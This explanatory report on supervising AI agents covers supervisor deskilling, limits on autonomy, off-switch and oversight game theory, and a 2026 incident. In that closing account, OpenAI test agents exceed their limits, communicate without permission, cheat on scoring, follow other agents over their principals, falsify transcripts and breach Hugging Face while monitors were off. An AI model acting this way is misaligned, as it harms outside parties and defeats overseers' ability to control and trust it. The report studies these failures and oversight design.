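Passi develops this concern with two researchers at Hugging Face in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). They argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them.

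The idea goes back to the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on the "ironies of automation" (1983). She considered operators whose remaining job was to monitor an automatic process and, when it went wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires an understanding of the process. As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates one of the ironies, the more advanced the control system, the more crucial the operator's contribution. Yet skills deteriorate without use. In a passage quoted by the aviation site Inner Airmanship (2018), Bainbridge warns that a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring a process "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they face the hardest cases when they are out of practice.

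Mitchell and colleagues add findings from later psychology. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what it means, and people tend to lose it when they stop doing a job and only watch. A developer who returns to an agent after an hour must work out what it has changed before she can judge its next step. Some experienced developers save time by assuming that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests, although the analysis based on a single fly also passed its test.

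Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on signs of users' approval. If tired supervisors approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more such summaries, which may make the next supervisor less likely to look closely. The researchers have not shown that this is happening.

The argument covers several problems that need different evidence. A supervisor's attention can flag within a session, as the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's 1,053 testers suggests, though a night's rest may restore it. Experts may also lose a skill over months of disuse, and rest won't bring it back. Beginners may never acquire the skill at all.

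### Measured evidence of lost skill

The best-known measurement comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that detects possible growths during a colonoscopy, and their doctors then used it on some days but not on others. A study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

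The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not be the only cause. The patients in the two periods differed, although the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, and this should have pushed the figure up. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can greatly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. It found no other study with direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way. One expert consulted for Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

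A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which did not differ reliably from their starting rate after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

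The Polish study tested doctors who still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian trial tested doctors who no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trainees' growing experience could have hidden a loss. Firms that adopt AI agents expect to keep using them, so they are more like the Polish clinics.

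Both results apply to agents only by analogy. A doctor using a detection aid still guides the instrument and inspects the bowel, whereas someone supervising an agent may do none of the underlying work. The effect on the supervisor could well be larger, but studies of colonoscopy can't show whether it is.

Evidence from programming is closer. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is a large part of a supervisor's job. The AI group was not reliably faster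 at the tasks.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the average for participants without AI. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more eager to learn.

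The experiment used a chat assistant, not an agent, and measured what people failed to learn, not what they forgot. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people had to think about the task to ask the assistant a question. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, so the finding runs against the company's commercial interest. Anthropic publicised the finding and said that people would still need the skills to catch errors.

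In *(Im)Paired Programming*, an experiment that did use an agent, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets, so they had to write the code themselves. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend the game without the agent, the agent group's lead nearly disappeared, even though it had started from better code.

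Seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for six who accepted changes by sending the next prompt. The first group also tended to know more about web programming beforehand, but still scored below the chatbot group's average. Reviewing an agent's work therefore seems a poor substitute for doing some of it. But the experiment measured how well students understood one program after a single session, and professional developers may review more carefully.

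Developers report similar problems. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named declining skills as a problem with AI tools. Respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often when they worked with AI, though they reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs. None of these studies tested how people performed without agents after months of supervising them, which would be the most useful test of Mitchell and colleagues' argument.

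### Remedies and who would pay for them

Mitchell and colleagues divide the remedies between the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers can build in deliberate pauses before consequential steps. The software might prompt the supervisor to record her own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to state the assumption behind her approval. It can also group related actions so that she reviews them together. Passi and Singh propose summaries that let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. In the fly experiment, clicking on the average would have shown the supervisor that it was based on a single fly.

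Employers can schedule breaks, rotate supervisors between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They can also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests can turn into workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to drop output targets that discourage careful review. Passi and Singh add that a supervisor needs the authority to stop the agent. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested them together on people who supervise agents.

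Developers would have to fund the design work and accept a product that feels slower to use. Employers would mainly lose working hours. If each of twenty employees spent half a day a fortnight working without AI, the employer would lose 5% of their time with the agents, equal to one full-time post. Computing costs matter too. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that token costs affected which code professional developers accepted and what they delegated. They may therefore skip a second explanation or check if it adds to the bill.

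A firm competing on speed may doubt that it would benefit from maintaining its scientists' skills, since a scientist skilled enough to notice an agent's failure may work for a rival by the time it happens. The firm may also not notice those skills disappearing. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that someone who uses AI to replace practice can produce the same assisted work as someone who uses it to support practice, though their skills differ.

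Customers may not demand the remedies either. The students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues preferred working with the agent even though they recognised that they understood their code less well with it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance. A laboratory that might have to retract a paper over a missed error has more reason to pay for the remedies. Legal duties such as those in the European Union's AI Act could impose some of the same costs on a firm's rivals.

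### Tools that raise a supervisor's ability

One argument for better tools is that people perform better while using them. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If the AI is always available, patients may be better off even if their doctor would do worse alone. Similarly, it could be acceptable for supervisors of agents to lose some unaided skill if they had dependable checking tools. Claude Code's classifier already blocks far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers refused. However, a checking tool can miss the same errors as the person relying on it. Checking results against the laboratory's reference values did not reveal the copied fly, and people who knew the method had to find it.

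AI tools can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand secondary-school pupils, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor improved their results on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they made a large gain of 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection also performed better in later colonoscopies, though the study looked back at the records of only six doctors. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking makes them hand less of it over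 to an AI assistant.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but reply that explanations can be wrong or inspire too much trust, and that no interface can fully prevent fatigue during a long session. That is a good reason to keep the breaks and rotations. But their claim that supervision degrades the supervisor is too general for the evidence so far, since the Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss and some programmers learned well with AI. Much seems to depend on whether people still do some of the thinking. Ryo can spot some errors at a glance from his graph of leg movements because he already knows how a fly walks. A new student would probably need to analyse some of the videos by hand before the graph was much help.

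## The proposal not to build fully autonomous agents

If people supervise agents poorly and may lose skill while doing it, developers could limit how much autonomy they give agents. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli proposed such a limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which they wrote at Hugging Face in early 2025. They think an agent can be worth its risks while people keep some control over it, but they want developers to stop short of systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance.

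### Five levels of autonomy

In an ordinary program, a programmer decides the steps. The Hugging Face scale ranks systems by how many of those decisions an AI model makes instead. The table applies the scale to a firm that uses AI to handle customers' emails.

| Level | What the model determines | Example | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The model summarises a complaint and the program displays the summary | Everything the program does |
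| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The model sends the complaint to billing or to repairs | How each path works |
| Tool call | How the program performs a function, including the tool and its inputs | The model picks the refund tool and fills in the customer's name and the amount | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | The model looks up the order, checks the warranty, issues a refund and writes to the customer | Which functions exist |
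| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The model has no tool for paying a foreign bank, so it writes a program that does so and runs it | Nothing, once the agent is running |

The largest change between levels of autonomy is the last one, from multi-step agents to fully autonomous agents. A multi-step agent may do things in an unexpected order, but it can use only the functions that a developer supplied. It can't send money abroad, for example, if none of those functions does so, and the developer can also block it from contacting outside systems. A fully autonomous agent can add to its own abilities by writing and running new programs, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

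### Why risk may grow with autonomy

The Hugging Face researchers collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. From these they identified 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and judged how greater autonomy would affect each. They expected it to increase both the benefits and the risks for efficiency, and to increase the risks for privacy, safety and security.

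Errors do more damage when nobody checks the intermediate steps. A clerk who reads a simple processor's summary of a complaint can compare it with the email, but if a multi-step agent misreads the complaint, the refund, the letter and the stock record may all be wrong before anyone looks. Operations that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. Automation bias makes such errors harder to catch.

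This assessment is based on reasoning, since the researchers did not count how often systems at each level caused harm. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, but their appendix lists some benefits, including the complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. Their case therefore depends on the judgement that the harms would outweigh these benefits.

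They also draw on the history of nuclear false alarms. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The episode is a good argument for keeping people in control of such decisions. But those people could check the warning against a second source of information, which someone approving an agent's command often lacks.

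Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden reach the same conclusion from a different definition in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025). They use a three-level scale from 1990. At the lowest level, a system achieves objectives that people have set. At the middle level it also adapts to changes in its surroundings, and at the highest it develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight.

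The most serious of their 12 arguments is that a system able to replace its original goal might adopt one that threatens humanity. They cite tests in which leading models that were strongly prompted to pursue a goal tried to disable the controls people used to oversee them. They also argue that models trained on human data pick up human prejudice and deceptiveness, and that attackers can corrupt a model with fewer than 50 doctored training examples. They refuse to put a time limit on their position, because some of the arguments would still apply to much better systems.

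The 12 arguments vary in strength. Job losses are a weak argument against full autonomy, because capable automation would cause them even if a person oversaw every system. Adewumi and colleagues also cite an OECD count in which AI incidents reported in the news rose from below 100 to more than 600 after early 2023. That rise came just after the launch of ChatGPT, so it partly reflects more people using AI and writing about it. The tests in which models tried to disable their controls are stronger evidence, because human oversight is of little use if the system can switch it off.

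### Objections to the proposal

It is hard to determine which systems a ban on fully autonomous agents would cover. Claude Code writes and runs new code, so the five-level table would put it at the top. The researchers' prose definition might exclude it, because a sandbox or permission system confines what its code can do. Adewumi and colleagues' definition would also exclude it, because the user sets the objective. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Depending on its wording, a ban could therefore prohibit a product that many programmers use every day, or no existing system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy.

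Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, would draw the line by the user's role instead. Their five levels go from the user operating the agent to collaborating with it, advising it, approving its actions and only observing it. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from what the agent is capable of, so a developer could offer the same model with the same tools at any level. An agent that writes code but waits for approval before running it leaves its user much more control than one that issues refunds all night from a fixed set of functions with nobody watching, although the Hugging Face scale ranks the refund agent as less autonomous.

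The Hugging Face researchers acknowledge that nobody has agreed on the details of the levels, but argue that naming them at least lets people single out the most dangerous one. That is a fair answer to critics who see no point in a scale, though a regulator would need a more exact definition. Testing whether people can still confine the agent, interrupt it and undo its work would probably serve better than testing whether it writes code. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify how autonomously an agent behaves, which would at least make that body responsible for applying a definition.

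A second objection is that many tasks benefit from autonomy. According to Anthropic, one team at the software company Adobe has agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries in over 30 languages, and its engineers review the finished code. In *Running auto mode in production*, another Anthropic article, Vorwerck points out that approval also becomes a bottleneck when many sessions run in parallel. Twenty agents that each issue a command every 30 seconds produce 40 commands a minute, more than anyone can read carefully.

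Much of this gain is available from multi-step agents, which the Hugging Face proposal allows. Software is a harder case, because the job itself is writing and running new code. Supporters of full autonomy also hope that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, would help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. The Hugging Face researchers answer that even such a system should stay under some human control. Adewumi and colleagues respond to the complaint that people are a bottleneck by saying that people would have no meaningful contribution left to make if they were removed. That would be a real loss, but in this reply the researchers don't dispute that the work would go faster.

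Another drawback, according to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), is that an agent can't resolve a conflict between values by itself if it isn't allowed to adjust its own objectives. For example, it couldn't choose between protecting one customer's privacy and protecting another's safety. The paper also notes that people may want to make such decisions themselves even if an agent could.

Human checks may also be too weak to be worth keeping. If reviewers approve nearly everything, a semi-autonomous agent may be only slightly safer than a fully autonomous one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* partly answers this by calling for dependable override systems and for ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits. Some limits, such as a sandbox, work even when no one is paying attention. But the paper also treats human judgement as essential in high-stakes decisions,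 and Mitchell and Ghosh, who co-wrote it, later argued that supervising agents wears that judgement down. Adewumi and colleagues leave the form of oversight to developers and others in each field. They count people's blind trust in AI as a reason for oversight, although people who trust AI blindly make poor overseers.

Neither paper explains what a developer should do if its rivals build fully autonomous agents. A company that holds back alone loses business, as in the races that economists model, while the dangerous agents reach the market anyway. Adewumi and colleagues mention an open letter in which more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter shows support for a common limit but doesn't bind anyone. Letting each developer choose its own form of oversight makes the problem worse, since the cheapest form will appeal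 to all of them.

### The off-switch game

A less strict approach is to build agents that do most steps themselves and leave the doubtful ones to a person. This works only if the agent lets the person stop it. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how uncertainty can remove that reason. In the game, a robot can act at once, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth zero. The robot aims to produce as much value as possible for the person, but it is unsure how much value the action has.

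Suppose the action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, and the person can tell which case it is and allows the action only when it would gain, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The robot therefore does better by 5 on average if it leaves the off switch alone.

More generally, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

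Δ = min(G, L)

where G is the expected gain from the good cases (here 9) and L is the expected loss from the bad ones (here 5). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person this advantage is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the action might turn out either way. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good has something to gain by waiting.

The result fails if the person chooses badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. If the overseer in the numerical example said yes or no by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 2 (half of 4), and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that is certain of its own estimate would also have no reason to wait for anyone who makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of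 the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to let people stop it but makes it less useful, especially when it has more options to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making agents as uncertain as possible. A developer whose customers reward decisive agents may be tempted to make its agents too confident, and therefore harder to correct.

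### The Oversight Game

In the off-switch game, the robot makes one decision and loses nothing by waiting. An agent at work may take hundreds of steps, and each question it asks takes up somebody's attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to cover both. At every step, an existing agent proposes an action. A control layer around it decides whether to act ("play") or to ask, and at the same time the person decides whether to trust or to check ("oversee"). The person can correct the action or shut the system down only when the control layer asks and the person checks. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

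The person therefore cannot stop an agent that chooses to act. Overman and Bayati set it up this way to represent situations where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible. They study when an agent would have good reason to ask voluntarily.

Researchers have proved that if an agent would do better by acting at some step than by asking, switching to acting there cannot make the person worse off. This alignment guarantee means a designer could give the agent more autonomy wherever that benefits the agent, without leaving the person worse off.

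The guarantee holds if the interaction is a Markov potential game. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the choices made in it. "Potential" means that both sides' incentives are reflected in a single shared score. When only one side changes its behaviour, its payoff rises or falls by exactly as much as the score, so an agent that improves its own payoff this way also raises the score.

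This alone doesn't protect the person, whose payoff is the shared score plus a remainder that depends on how the agent behaves. Overman and Bayati add an "ask-burden" condition, which requires that the remainder not fall when the agent stops asking. Then, if acting benefits the agent, the score rises, and since the remainder doesn't fall, the person's payoff can't fall either. The condition would fail for a trainee scientist who learns something from every question the agent asks. An agent that stopped asking might finish more work and still leave her worse off.

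The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and checking. The guarantee is then almost obvious, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. Getting a real agent and a real organisation to share a reward is harder. Overman and Bayati present their conditions as specifications for designers to meet.

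They also calculate what happens when the match is imperfect. If each side's payoff differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a switch to acting that benefits the agent can cost the person no more than

4κ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. This limit can be loose. In one test, a simulated agent had to cross a grid with patches of lava, and the two sides paid different costs for asking and checking. With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the formula allows a loss of 200, four times the penalty for stepping into lava. The actual result was much better. The agent learned to ask at about 40% of steps, the simulated overseer checked at about 32%, and the agent stopped entering the lava altogether.

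### The tool-use experiment

Overman and Bayati's main test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant has vague instructions and tools such as email, payments and smart locks. An AI model turned each scenario into a map of safe and risky steps. The researchers then trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one to play the agent and the other to play the human overseer. Each copy learned separately from the same reward. The researchers used 114 scenarios for training and the other 30 for testing, and repeated the whole process ten times.

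In one scenario, a user is hosting a party from 8 p.m. and asks the assistant to give everyone invited by email access to the front door. The assistant can search the mailbox without asking, but it might pick the wrong invitation and let in the wrong people, and the user hasn't said when access should end. Overman and Bayati estimate an expected score of about +21 if the assistant asks only about these two points, −32 if it never asks and −18 if it asks at every step. The +21 looks too high because it leaves out half the penalty for the questions and the chance that the overseer halts the job. Calculated the same way as the −18, it comes to between +10 and +13, which is still well above the other two scores.

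After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated overseer checked at 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. Before training, both already did so at about 85% of risky steps, but also at 40% to 50% of safe ones. Much of what they learned was therefore when not to ask or check, which is what a user with approval fatigue would want from an agent.

The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate without exchanging messages about it. It is much weaker evidence about human oversight. The overseer was a language model, which doesn't get bored after 50 prompts as a person might. The simulation's rules guaranteed a safe outcome whenever the agent asked and the overseer checked, so no check ever failed. Risky steps were also easy to recognise. Acting alone at one of them led to harm at least 70% of the time, and the description often mentioned what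 was missing, such as the end time for the party guests. In ordinary coding, a dangerous command is rare and may look much like the harmless ones around it.

### What a question is worth

The benefit of asking first depends on how good the check is. In the earlier example, an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1, so acting without asking is worth 4 on average. Suppose a check catches a share q of the bad actions and never blocks a good one. It then prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 50 × q, or 5q. Asking is worthwhile only if doing so reduces the value by less than 5q.

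Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At q = 0.136, asking is worthwhile only if the loss from delay and effort is below 0.68. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and q = 0.89 raises that limit to 4.45, so the better check justifies more than six times as much delay and effort. False alarms lower both limits. If a check also blocks 5% of good actions, the loss is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, which is about two thirds of the weaker check's value and a tenth of the stronger one's.

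A question can also fail because of how the person interprets it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot about to lift an item from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a failing bracket that the operator can't see, and lifting the item would lead to an average loss of 840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard and expects a gain of 430 if there is none. Her expected gain is therefore 49, so she would approve the lift even if the robot asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot lifts the item without asking, and the load falls.

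The operator can avoid the accident if she knows that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, because she then treats the question as a warning and stops the lift. The robot may still be unsure whether she cares more about safety or speed. Tong shows that asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would want to stop is greater than the loss from asking divided by the harm avoided, here 100/840 or about 12%. The model hasn't been tested on real operators, but it suggests another reason why constant prompts work badly. Somebody who has approved 200 routine commands has no reason to treat the next prompt as a warning. Tong therefore suggests keeping questions rare enough to be informative.

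All these calculations assume that whoever decides how often the agent asks bears both the delay from asking and the harm from bad actions. A firm often bears all of the delay but only part of the harm. Suppose each question causes a delay valued at 1 and the check catches 89% of bad actions. Asking then has a net benefit of 3.45 overall. But if the firm bears only a tenth of any harm, because the rest falls on customers or strangers, the check saves it just 0.445, which is less than it loses to the delay. The firm will set its agent not to ask. Over 1,000 such actions, it saves 1,000 in delay and suffers 445 in extra harm, while other people suffer about 4,000.

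Competition can widen this gap. If customers leave for a faster agent, each question may cost the firm 5 in lost business, even though the customer loses only 1 by waiting. Most of that 5 isn't lost to society, because a rival makes the sale. But even a firm that paid for all the harm its agent caused would now choose not to ask, because asking saves it only 4.45. If every competitor had to ask at the same points, no firm would lose customers to a rival by asking.

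The Oversight Game's guarantee doesn't solve this problem, because somebody has to choose the penalty for unsafe actions. If the firm sets the penalty to cover only the harm it expects to pay for, its agent and supervisor can have exactly the same reward, meet every condition of the theorem, and still skip questions that would have protected outsiders.

Firms would have more reason to ask if they were liable for more of the harm. With the 89% check and a delay cost of 1, asking is worthwhile once the firm bears more than about 22% of the harm. With the testers' 13.6% check, the firm would have to bear nearly three quarters of the harm, even if the delay cost were half as large.

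## OpenAI slows training after its agents breach Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI went beyond their intended limits, coordinated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, all without being told to. Hugging Face could not have stopped the test, so control depended on OpenAI's staff, some of whom had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier.

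The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories.

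### What OpenAI's staff knew

The first signs came during training. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file asked other agents for it, although it should have been working alone. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were communicating, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI's technical account of the incident includes this advice but not the reasons for it.

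A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. On 5 July security staff opened an incident, found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and took it offline. They revoked the agents' access and closed the weakness they had found. But the people leading the response did not know how the agents had been communicating or understand why it mattered, so they treated the incident as a security fault rather than as agents escaping their limits. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were outside their limits again the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

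Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the breach and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

Agents set off the 19 July alert by acting against OpenAI's own infrastructure, separately from the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI's monitoring had missed that break-in while it was happening. Even without the alert, OpenAI might have learned that its agents were responsible, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces of OpenAI's systems in the attack.

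Torreggiani and colleagues write that OpenAI did not detect the activity until mid-July. According to the technical report, however, staff detected parts of it in May and June, but the people who saw it either did not treat it as a reason to stop or did not get the information to those who could.

OpenAI staff halted the active ExploitGym runs soon after investigating the alert, and on 20 July they blocked the test altogether. Shutting down the whole family of research models took until 23 July, and staff found one more copy in use on 29 July. In Passi and Singh's terms, OpenAI had considerable control, but too little knowledge and observation to intervene in time to help Hugging Face.

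### Why the agents kept going

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, played a smaller part.

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the behaviour. The agents cheated to raise their scores, rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of these attempts, which made the model more likely to cheat again.

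The test itself made the problem worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join these discussions.

METR and OpenAI differ slightly on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were mainly looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they were primarily trying to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the answer to their task but reasoned that the scoring program would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

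Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on real systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent told it to. Others refused to take part. The agents therefore had some representation of the limits OpenAI wanted, but many did not act on it, and some treated another agent's instruction as permission even though that agent had no authority to give it.

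An agent in the Oversight Game could ask a person when it was unsure. The ExploitGym agents had no comparable option that would earn a reward. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

### The monitoring that was not running

For the test, OpenAI had deliberately turned off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, because they would have interfered with measuring what the model could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. In later tests, adding the product's instructions and surrounding software reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

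The other missing protection was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which AI models check an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI used this on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems or networks. It had evidently underestimated the risk of a test that encouraged agents to attack software while their usual safeguards were off.

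The need to measure a model's full ability does not explain this second gap, because a monitor that only alerts people does not stop the model from using that ability. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, described watching agents' records as "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably right, but OpenAI improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the earlier version would have done. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. People received the 27 June alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

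Falsified records can also mislead a monitor. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders use.

### What outside investigators could check

Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 unredacted transcripts and invited them back when they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis.

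The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. The account of what staff knew in May, why they let the run continue in June and how they responded in July therefore comes from OpenAI alone. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it.

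OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except for a general description of its scope and terms. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. There was also too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

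METR disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the findings about the agents, which rest on a large body of records, but the investigators had reasons to be polite about OpenAI.

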